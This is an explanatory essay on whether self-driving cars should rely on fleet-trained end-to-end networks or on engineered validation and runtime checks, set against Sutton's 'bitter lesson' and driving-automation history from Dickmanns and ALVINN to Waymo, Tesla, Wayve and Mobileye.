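# Fleet data or engineered validation in self-driving cars, and what the bitter lesson suggests

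## The two approaches and the terms of the dispute

A self-driving car turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Nearly all developers now give a large part of that work to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Some expect a large enough network, trained on enough recorded driving, to become safe enough to drive alone. Others think the car also needs engineered checks around the learned part, and separate proof that it is safe, before it drives without a person.

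In August 2026 Waymo argued publicly for engineered validation. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and leads the robotaxi business. It made its case in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* and in an interview that Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, gave for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried "pure end-to-end" systems, in which a single network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands, and found them "not able to meet our safety bar" at the scale it operates. Axios put Tesla and Wayve, among others, on the opposing side. Tesla, the electric carmaker, trains on recordings from its customers' cars. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, trains one large network and sells it to carmakers.

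Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all have a financial stake in the dispute. Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the whole industry would favour the company with the longest testing record. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Tesla and Wayve may be playing down the separate parts in their own software because investors like the story of a radical break.

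### A child behind a stopped car

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car that was queueing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried into the street through the gap between that car and the tall SUV ahead of it. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked and hit her. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). (The NTSB is the US board that investigates transport accidents.)

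In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo put the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimated from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so by these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars nearby. Waymo's comparison doesn't address whether 17 mph was the right speed before the girl became visible, because it covers only the braking after that point.

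### Who has to see her

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard for describing automation, sorts driving features by what the human still has to do. At Level 1, which the standard calls driver assistance, the software either steers or controls speed, but not both. At Level 2, called partial driving automation, the software does both while the driver watches for hazards, responds to them and corrects the software. In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers Level 2 as well. At Level 3, the software drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the level of driverless operation, the software does the whole driving task within set limits, such as certain streets. It also handles its own failures, which includes reaching a safe stop, so no human has to stand ready.

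The level describes the role that the design gives the human, whatever the human actually does. For example, under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard's official summary, someone who uses adaptive cruise control and ignores the road is still the driver. Level 4 allows people to help remotely. In the Santa Monica crash, the software alone was responsible for braking for the girl. Afterward, a Waymo agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the curb. SAE International classes such directions as remote assistance, which is advice to the car and does not count as driving.

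Supervised miles, with a human ready to intervene, provide different information from driverless miles. If a Level 2 car's software fails to detect a girl in the street and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash, but the clean record reflects the software and the human together. If the driver brakes early out of nervousness, nobody finds out whether the software would have handled the situation. Waymo calls the plan of improving a driver-assistance product until it can drive alone a "false summit".

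In 2026 the companies were at very different stages of deployment. Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week, according to Electrek, a trade site often critical of Tesla. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reported that Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road in Austin for paying customers in September, at a launch closed to the press. Wayve's London rides with Uber began with safety drivers behind the wheel, according to AInauten's *Wayve, Uber Bring Robotaxi Rides to London*, which summarizes Bloomberg's coverage.

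### How software learns to brake for her

The older approach splits driving software into modules. If a girl is ahead of the car, the perception module detects her and outputs something like "pedestrian, eight metres ahead, moving left". The prediction module estimates where she will be in a second. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, then brakes. Engineers choose what each module passes to the next, so after a crash they can check perception's output to see whether it detected her.

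That interface is also the weak point. If the format has fields only for position, speed and object type, the planner may never receive information about the half-open car door she came out of. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, makes much the same complaint about the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning.

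A single-network system has no such hand-made boundaries. It takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path or a set of controls. The car might slow down for an open door near a school without anyone having written a rule about doors. However, failures are harder to trace. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, disputes how serious this drawback is. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said good tools now exist for understanding how such networks reason. He also thinks it naive to expect engineers to be able to trace an outcome in any complex intelligent machine to one line of code.

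People often use "end-to-end" as another name for the single network, which causes confusion. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that the phrase describes a way of training. A program measures the error in the final driving decision, works out how much each adjustable number in the software contributed to it, and changes all of them slightly to reduce it, including those in perception. When engineers train perception separately, they penalize it for each object it misses, and missing a mailbox may count as much as missing a child's foot under a bumper. End-to-end training gives the foot more weight because missing it leads to a worse driving decision.

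Software with distinct parts can also be trained end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained this way that still produces explicit lists of objects, which engineers and other software can check. Since Waymo uses end-to-end training itself, its objection to "pure" end-to-end systems is to their use of a single network.

The network also needs a target to learn from. In imitation learning, the target is whatever a human driver did in the recorded situation. Examples are easy to collect because every recorded trip supplies them, but the network can learn the wrong reason for an action. The blogger qwagrox gives the standard illustration of this "causal confusion" in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. Human drivers tend to brake when the car ahead shows brake lights, though the real reason is often a red light further on. A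 network may learn to brake only in response to the brake lights. It could also learn from many drivers to slow down for a crossing guard, and then fail to slow at a school that has none. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the software tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Waymo trains its driver partly in this way.

There is a similar division between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test shows the software a recording of a person driving and compares its prediction with what the driver did next. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. A closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, lets the software's action change what happens next.

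The Santa Monica case shows why the difference matters. Suppose the software starts to brake 0.3 seconds later than the driver in a recording did. At 17 mph, the car travels about 2.3 metres in that time. If it then brakes hard, at 0.8 g on a dry road, it hits the girl at nearly 15 mph instead of 6 mph. The delay barely changes the average error over thousands of mostly uneventful clips, but a closed-loop test registers the collision.

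### Three questions inside one slogan

"Data or validation" sounds like a single choice. It runs together three questions that a company can answer separately.

The dispute involves three questions. The first is how the driving ability is produced. Engineers can program it, a network can learn it, or the two methods can be combined. The second is what may overrule that ability on the road. A runtime check is a separate part of the car's software that can reject or replace a planned action while the car is driving. The third is what evidence justifies release. Validation is the gathering of that evidence, before and after release, and a safety case is the document that brings it together. Waymo (2023) describes a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver, with the evidence for that decision.

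The Santa Monica crash involves all three. Training gave the car its ability to recognise a child and brake. A runtime check could have rejected a path that ran into her once she was in view, but it would have done less about the approach speed. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so a car doing 17 passes a simple speed-limit check there unless someone has thought to add a stricter rule for school streets at half past eight. Before releasing the car to drive empty, Waymo needed grounds for believing that the software behaves acceptably around schools in general, and one crash with minor injuries cannot settle whether it does.

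Waymo uses learning to answer the question about ability and engineering to answer the other two. Its learned model proposes a path, and a separate onboard layer verifies it. Waymo releases a new version only after using its safety framework to confirm what it calls "the absence of unreasonable risk". It has published the criteria for that decision (Waymo, 2025). Although the onboard layer is itself partly learned, it is "engineered" in the sense that it has a separate job and fixed limits to enforce.

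Other companies combine the two approaches differently. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that Matt Cragun of the chip company NVIDIA presented one such design at an industry summit in September 2026. In it, a classical system and a learned one each propose a path, and an arbitration layer picks between them in real time. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that attempts to join a rules-based system to a learned one often "get the worst of both worlds". But he also said in that interview that Wayve cannot just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away", and that its design has to support a robust safety case. Wayve's diagram of its software includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

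Fleet data, meaning recordings from many cars in ordinary use, can be used for validation as well as training. For example, engineers can train the network on a recording of a child running into the road, or hold the recording back and use it as a test.

The dispute often gets mixed up with a separate one about sensors and maps. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it relies on detailed maps. Tesla uses only cameras. Wayve trains on cars with and without lidar and does not use detailed maps. A difference in safety between Waymo and Tesla could therefore come from any of these choices, and we cannot tell which from their crash rates alone.

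### What each camp claims, and what would count against it

The case for fleet data starts from the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause much of the remaining risk. Engineers cannot list these in advance, so hand-written rules have gaps where the danger is. Human drivers deal with such situations every day, and a large fleet records them. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Elluswamy describes a "Niagara Falls of data", equal to 500 years of driving every day. A network trained on this data can learn judgments that nobody knows how to write down, such as when to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle. Further progress comes from more data and computing power. Elluswamy, as qwagrox quotes him, places this approach on the right side of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's thesis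 that general methods able to use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Kendall puts more weight on variety than on volume. No training set will hold every event, so the network must cope with things it has never seen, and Wayve's network was driving journalists around Tokyo four months after its first drive there.

This position can be tested. Supporters expect something like a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. It would count heavily against them if Tesla's fleet kept growing but its rate of serious errors levelled off well above what driverless operation requires. The same would be true if a series of companies reached large driverless service only after adding an independent check, and logs showed that the check had prevented crashes the network would have caused. Understanding AI has predicted that Wayve will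 need to add information sources that are easier to test as it nears commercial service.

Supporters of engineered validation accept most of what the other camp says about learning. Waymo, for example, prefers a few large models to many small ones and appeals to the same scaling laws. But they argue that a learned system, however good on average, still makes occasional confident errors, and that errors on the road can't be undone. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Thirumalai told Axios. Serious crashes are rare per mile, so a network can perform well for a long time before an important fault shows up. A separate check catches some of those faults on the road. Building the system from parts with known jobs also lets engineers test each part, for instance by checking whether perception found every pedestrian in a scene. Some faults appear only when the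 software alone is responsible for driving, so no number of supervised miles can replace driverless ones.

The clearest evidence against the need for an independent check would be a single-network car that had none, drove tens of millions of driverless miles in ordinary city traffic, and injured people as rarely as Waymo's cars do. Logs could also weaken the case for the check if they showed that it almost never changed a dangerous plan, or that it caused about as many bad stops as it prevented crashes. The demand for proof before release is harder to refute, because a car can only build a good road record after release, while the public bears the risk. That demand would be much weaker if systems with thorough safety cases crashed as often as systems without them.

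## Sutton's bitter lesson and the objections to it

The bitter lesson comes from the history of programs that play games, recognise speech and label images, not from work on self-driving cars. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, set it out in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about two pages.

Sutton argues that researchers plan projects around the computers they have, even though computation has been getting exponentially cheaper for decades. If computing power stays fixed, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and a program full of special-purpose knowledge is poorly suited to using it, so its progress levels off. The breakthrough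 comes from people who scaled up search or learning, general methods that keep improving as computers do. Search means trying many possible actions and comparing where they lead, and learning means adjusting a program from examples or experience.

Sutton wrote that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and researchers become attached to their approach. So his claim is about how research tends to go, and he supports it with history.

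### The four cases

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of move sequences on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and they complained that people don't play by brute force. Go researchers also tried hard to avoid search, by building human knowledge of the game into their programs. About twenty years after Deep Blue, Go programs won by combining search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate who is winning.

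Speech recognition went the same way earlier. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. By Sutton's account, the statistical methods won, and deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, simple solids called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Neural networks replaced all of these. Alexei Efros (2023), a vision researcher at Berkeley, wrote in a lecture slide that 80% of papers from before 2013 became obsolete.

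Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who calls himself a non-expert outsider, went back to a paper by three of Deep Blue's builders. The machine examined some 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One concerned a rook with a pawn blocking its path up the board. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon move out of the way, the rook earned about half the credit it would get for a clear path. The builders considered that feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Many other features came from studying games that earlier versions had lost, which is similar to what engineers at a driving company do after a crash.

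Nielsen accepts that Sutton may be right about the long run. AlphaZero, a later program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and soon played better than any human. But Nielsen thinks, though he admits it is a guess, that the same approach tried in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Sutton's claim is about what works best "ultimately", which doesn't specify a date. A company deciding how to build a robotaxi for the next five years could accept the whole lesson and still choose a hybrid.

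The lesson has, if anything, looked stronger since 2019. The economic historian Brad DeLong wrote in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) that GPT-style models have proved it "much truer than Sutton would have dared imagine" for problems of search and learning. He also asked whether it has limits, and where they lie.

### From board games to roads

Sutton's essay is about computation and mentions large training sets only once, in the passage on speech. Given the rules, AlphaZero could turn more computing power directly into more experience by playing itself, without recordings of human games. A carmaker can't produce real miles that way. Tesla's advantage over Waymo is the number of cars on the road, and the history of chess and Go doesn't show that the largest collection of recordings wins. Read strictly, the lesson favours a company with a huge simulator at least as much as one with a huge fleet.

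Tesla is building a simulator too. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) described a neural network that generates video for all eight of a car's cameras and responds to the driving software's steering and braking. Engineers can replay a year-old mistake with new software, or make a car in a recorded scene cut across the Tesla's path. They can also let the driving software practise in the simulator by reinforcement learning. This is the part of Tesla's programme that most resembles Sutton's cases. But the simulator first had to learn from recorded driving, so its realism in rare situations probably still depends on what the fleet has encountered.

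Games also have a clear score. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) attributes the steady progress of computer chess to this, since a new idea counted as a contribution if it made a chess program play better. Driving has no such simple score. Elluswamy's example is braking for an obstacle. A car can keep its speed and brake late, or brake early and more smoothly, and the right balance depends on the speed and the situation. He said Tesla used to work with explicit modules, which were much easier to debug, and gave them up partly because nobody could express such preferences well in code.

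The lack of a score also makes self-driving systems hard to test, whereas chess researchers could use the results of games. Elluswamy discussed three main difficulties and ranked evaluation as the worst. The other two were understanding what the network is doing and reducing some two billion pieces of input to a steering and an acceleration command. A random sample of fleet recordings is mostly boring highway driving, so Tesla's engineers have to assemble balanced test sets, which he called "very tedious work".

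Failure was harmless in Sutton's examples. A program can lose a million games of Go while it learns without hurting anyone, whereas a car can make its worst mistakes safely only in a simulator. Nobody had to show before the match that Deep Blue would not blunder, either. The bitter lesson is about which methods reach the highest performance, and Sutton doesn't discuss how a regulator could know in advance that the performance is high enough.

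So the lesson, even if entirely true, applies mainly to how to produce driving ability. One can extend it to runtime checks by arguing that a hand-written check is built-in human knowledge and will hold the system back. This is partly right, since a rule that forbids the oncoming lane would stop a car from steering around Elluswamy's deep puddle. But the argument supports replacing crude checks with better or learned ones, not removing checks altogether.

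### Sutton on copying people

Fleet data mostly records what people did, and Sutton has doubts about learning from that. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which train on huge amounts of human text. He said these models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". A network that learns by imitation from fleet recordings learns from the same kind of example.

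Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and the supply of text is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

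Patel replied that learning from experience needs a starting point. A network that has copied people gets some answers right from the beginning, and rewards can then improve it. He pointed to language models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that researchers could have started with human knowledge in all of his cases, and that in practice this has always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into that approach. The Go programs support his view, since AlphaGo learned from human games before it played itself, while AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger.

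However, driving differs from Go in a way that supports Patel's argument. A good Go move is good whatever people usually play, but a car shares the road with people who expect it to drive roughly as a human would, so copying human drivers is partly a way of learning local conventions. Sutton's alternative also needs a goal, since without one, he said, there is no sense of better or worse. In chess the goal is to win, but for driving somebody has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk to a pedestrian. Elluswamy wants the car to learn that trade-off from recordings of human drivers. Teslarati quotes him as saying that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". He is therefore citing the bitter lesson in support of a kind of training that Sutton expects to lose, at least while it consists mainly of copying people.

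Sutton was just as sceptical about how networks handle new situations. He said that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, will find a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work well on other problems. When a network does generalise well, he said, it is because researchers have adjusted it until it does. Patel disagreed, citing the improving design sense of AI coding agents. Kendall hopes that Wayve's network will cope with things it has never seen. If Sutton is right, that depends on the judgment of Wayve's engineers as well as on the variety of its data.

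Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

### Where the human knowledge goes

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, replied to the essay about a week after it came out. In *A Better Lesson* he argued that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. Convolutional networks, then the great success in image labelling, work partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, and label the images.

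In one of Brooks's examples, a network trained for cars classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red. But the colour a camera records depends on the light, and training on tens of millions of images had not taught the network to correct for that. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach it, but Brooks thinks that would build in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-correction stage by hand.

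Sutton had already granted that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so he and Brooks differ partly over how much built-in structure would contradict the lesson. A reader commenting under Brooks's post suggests a better dividing line, building in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not right ones. "A pedestrian still exists when a van passes in front of her" meets that test, but "Never enter the oncoming lane" would also rule out some right solutions.

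Sutton lists space and objects among the things that people should stop building into AI systems. Brown IVL (2026), a vision lab at Brown University, replies that three-dimensional structure is not a hand-crafted assumption in the way that a linguist's grammar is. On that view, giving a car a lidar's distance readings isn't the kind of shortcut Sutton warned about.

Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, thinks the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Only some of driving fits that description. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or about 3.7 metres from 17 mph at 0.8 g, and data from a bigger fleet won't improve on that formula. But nobody has a formula for whether a bird means to cross the road. Elluswamy showed one Tesla waiting for the last of a line of chickens to cross, and another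 backing up to go around some geese that were standing still.

Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He said that chip progress was slowing and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Nielsen expected a gradual slowdown, with perhaps another millionfold gain in computing power per unit of cost over the next few decades, and he noted that organisations would also spend more on training. They did so with language models in the following years. Brooks's objection still partly holds inside the car, because the software has to run on the car's own power supply and processor.

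### Mobileye's case against relying on one network

The most detailed argument against a single network comes from Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye. The company also has a stake, since it sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers and competes with Tesla's approach. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) called end-to-end learning, meaning a single network from sensors to controls, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving. They still consider learning itself crucial.

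They say a single network is insufficient because a driving system has to meet three demands. First, the public should be able to see and influence how the system trades safety against usefulness. Their example is how fast to drive past parked cars when a child might run out between them, which is the issue in Santa Monica. Second, engineers should be able to fix a repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the driving worse. Third, failures must be extremely rare. They say a single network is also unnecessary because developers of language models were already attaching calculators and other ordinary code to their models, and small dedicated models were beating much larger ones at specific tasks.

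Some of their argument is dated, because it relied on the "embarrassing mistakes" of 2023 language models, and language models have improved enormously since then. On transparency, Elluswamy replies that engineers can prompt Tesla's network to output the objects and free space around the car, or to explain a decision in plain language. That helps with debugging, but the network's explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the action. The worry about repairs has held up better. Sutton, who has no stake in Mobileye's dispute, told Patel that training a network on something new often interferes catastrophically with what it had learned before.

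### Bias and variance

In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) restated the disagreement in terms of two kinds of error. Bias is error from built-in assumptions, which prevent a system from representing everything that matters. Variance is error from limited data, which leads a system to fit chance patterns in its training examples and do worse on new ones.

An invented example shows why more data reduces only the variance. Suppose perception sends the planner data about parked cars but not about open doors. On half the streets with parked cars, the right speed is 20 mph. On the other half, doors are open, children may step out, and the right speed is 10 mph. The planner can't tell these streets apart, so the best it can learn is the average, 15 mph, and the resulting 5 mph error on every street is the bias. The variance arises because the planner has to estimate that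 average from n recordings, and a small sample may contain too many streets of one kind. The expected squared error is 25 + 25/n, which is 26 with 25 recordings and 25.01 with 2,500. More recordings can't bring it below 25, so an engineer has to add open doors to the interface.

A single network that receives the camera images can learn both speeds, so it avoids that floor. But training has to pick out the doors from millions of pixels that all vary at once, and with too few examples the network may respond to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the parked cars. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe the popular case for end-to-end driving as a plan to start with no bias and reduce the variance with data. An engineered system has some bias but needs far less data.

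They admit that neither description is quite fair. A single network has some bias too, because it must fit on the car's computer. An engineered system can reduce its bias by adding a part that bypasses the list of objects, and a single network can adopt part of the engineered approach by learning to output that list alongside the driving commands. Mobileye gives the example of odd-looking farm vehicles, which stand at the roadside far more often than they block the lane. A network that learns only from driving decisions learns little from the parked ones, but if it must also detect every vehicle in view, it learns from all of them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that this is why Tesla bought 2,000 lidars, which can supply accurate distances for training. Elluswamy agrees that such extra outputs can help the network learn the right controls.

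The two Mobileye executives also find hand-written code in Tesla's method, in the place Brooks would have looked. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove recordings of this from the training data. The code that removes them can have bugs, which the executives think may be harder to find than bugs in the driving software.

Brady Neal, a machine learning researcher, has argued that the textbook version of this trade-off misleads people about neural networks. It implies that a more flexible model will, past some point, do worse on new data. The abstract of *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, a talk at MIT's CBMM, describes the "double descent" curve that replaces it. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, then rises, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly. So a huge network doesn't necessarily have high variance.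 Mobileye's argument still holds in a narrower form, because no network can learn much about an event that hardly ever appears in its data.

### How long the tail takes

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz then estimated how long it might take to remove rare failures one at a time. For systems that let the driver look away, Mobileye and carmakers aim for one failure in 10 million hours of driving. In 2024, Tesla's software had one critical intervention in about 10 hours, according to a public tracking site. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagined a much better system that fails once in a million hours because it has 1,000 different faults, each occurring once in a billion hours. To reach the target, engineers must remove 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day would encounter about one fault a day, so they estimated that the job would take around three years, even if every repair worked and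 broke nothing else.

That is too optimistic for their own scenario. As the faults disappear, the remaining ones take longer to find, and by the end the fleet meets only one every ten days. The whole process takes a little over six years. Ten million cars would need less than eight months, though, so the example is also a good argument for a large fleet. The time needed depends on how many faults there are and how rare each one is, which nobody knows, as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say.

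*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, an earlier Mobileye paper (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), suggests a way to avoid the wait by showing that a system made of separate parts can need exponentially fewer examples than a single network. Suppose an accident requires three parts to fail at once, and each fails once in a million cases. If the failures are nearly independent, the chance of all three is about 1.3 in a billion billion. Engineers need only enough data to measure each part's one-in-a-million failure rate.

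The parts may not be "nearly independent", because conditions such as heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar together. If all three parts always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still one in a million, rather than one in a million trillion. Checking for independence also takes a lot of data. To confirm that a second sensor still fails only once in a million cases when the first has failed, engineers would need about a million failures of the first, and so about a trillion examples. Assuming independence therefore replaces most of the data they would otherwise need.

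The proof also excludes accidents that happen even though every part worked as intended. The paper gives an exploding tyre as an example and treats such events as nearly impossible. An accident in which a car approaches a school too fast, detects the child promptly and brakes hard could belong in the same group.

Mobileye's latest argument, in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), is about how networks learn rare cases. Most traffic situations allow several good actions, but a recording shows only one. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the two examples push the network's parameters in different directions. Over many routine examples, these pushes add up to random noise that grows with the square root of the amount of training. A rare case pushes consistently in one direction, but only when it appears.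 For its effect to stand out from the noise, a case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training data.

They proved this for a small artificial network, with examples arriving at their natural frequency. Tesla's engineers instead throw away most of the boring driving and use automatic triggers to collect unusual events. If they make a rare case a hundred times more common in the training set, the training needed falls by a factor of ten thousand under the same formula, provided the fleet has met the case often enough to supply varied examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for this approach. They now write that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work", and they criticize simply collecting more data.

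## Self-driving projects from the 1980s to today

Engineers have been training neural networks to steer cars since the late 1980s, and this history fits Sutton's account less well than the cases he cites do.

### Dickmanns and the physics of the road

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, built cars that steered by camera using hand-written models of the road. In 1985, his group chose motorway driving as its first task because motorway lanes and curves follow strict construction rules and pedestrians rarely appear.

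Computers of the time couldn't process whole video images fast enough, so the group used physics to narrow the search. The software kept an estimate of where the lane and the other vehicles were and how they were moving. It predicted how they would look in the next image, a twenty-fifth of a second later, and searched only the small areas where it expected to find an edge. It then used the difference between the edge's predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate. In *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns estimated that this kind of feedback made image processing ten to a hundred times more efficient.

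People supplied nearly all the knowledge. To track a distant car, the software looked for a U-shape formed by the bottom and lower sides of its rear, since reflections made the roofline unreliable. A lane change was a stored sequence of steering movements, adjusted for speed. Learning from observation was still under development.

In 1994 the group's car VaMP drove in ordinary three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h, tracking as many as ten other vehicles. A year later it travelled more than 1,600 km to a meeting in Odense, Denmark. It drove about 95% of the distance automatically and reached 180 km/h. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's own site. A safety driver supervised the car, triggering each of the roughly 400 lane changes because it had no rear view on that trip, and watching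 for distant obstacles at top speed.

VaMP's failures were easy to explain. Its black-and-white cameras couldn't distinguish the yellow lines at roadworks from the white ones underneath, and cars that cut in very close entered its field of view too late. The group knew it needed to add colour and a wider view, but its main conclusion was that the next system should judge the quality of its own results and detect errors at every level. Dickmanns considered city traffic out of reach for the computers he had.

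### ALVINN, and why its inventor dropped it

Dean Pomerleau took the opposite approach at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. Its output was one of 45 steering directions. The network learned the strength of each of its roughly 37,000 connections during training.

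Pomerleau thought it would be too hard to collect enough varied pictures of real roads, so he wrote a program that drew artificial ones from nearly 200 parameters, such as road width, curvature and shadow. After training on 1,200 of these pictures, ALVINN drove the van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. The university's best hand-written system drove the same course at a metre per second, with a faster computer, but it had taken many months of programming and tuning, while ALVINN had trained in half an hour.

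The half hour doesn't include the work on the road generator, into which people had built their knowledge. When the artificial roads curved less than the real one, ALVINN failed at sharp bends. Pomerleau therefore switched to imitation learning, in which ALVINN learned from a person driving the van (*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*).

This caused two new problems. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording had no examples of steering back to it. And during a long straight stretch, the network lost its ability to take curves. For the first problem, Pomerleau's software shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 cm, up to 1.75 metres either way, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the centre. For the second, it kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced mainly those the network already handled well with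 new ones.

With these additions, ALVINN could learn a road in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 mph, which gave it a third of a mile of data. It then drove at 20 mph, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile at a time. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. He argued that Dickmanns had given up generality to reach high speeds. Dickmanns replied that neural networks had so far controlled either steering or speed but never both, while his cars controlled both and monitored traffic.

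ALVINN fell out of use because it had to be retrained whenever the road changed its appearance. Retraining took about two minutes, which Pomerleau pointed out is too long at 55 mph in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent filed in 1995. The car would travel nearly two miles in that time.

The patent describes his replacement, RALPH, which Pomerleau (1995), in *RALPH*, divided into three steps:

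1. The software converts a patch of the road ahead into a small overhead view, 32 pixels by 30.
2. It tries out several possible curvatures, nine in the patent's example. For each, it slides the rows of pixels sideways as if to straighten a road with that bend. When the guess is right, lane lines, ruts and oil stains all turn into vertical streaks, and adding up each column of pixels gives a profile with clear peaks.
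3. It compares this profile with a stored one from the middle of a straight lane. The sideways shift that makes them match is the car's distance from the centre.

Like ALVINN, RALPH could use whatever marks a road had. But Pomerleau had written the geometry himself, so when the asphalt changed, RALPH only had to update its stored profile and had nothing else to relearn. Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student on the project, recalled in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995* that Pomerleau had the idea for RALPH while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains and abandoned ALVINN immediately. Within four or five months, RALPH matched ALVINN on local roads.

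That July the two men drove a minivan equipped with RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego. RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The men had to steer on new asphalt without lane markings, and when low sun or shadows made the image hard to interpret. They also worked the throttle and brake themselves, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes, so the famous 98% figure covers only steering.

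Pomerleau's decision is awkward for anyone who cites the bitter lesson. He had good reason to favour his own neural network, but he replaced it with hand-written geometry, which worked better on the computers he had.

### Learning inside an engineered car

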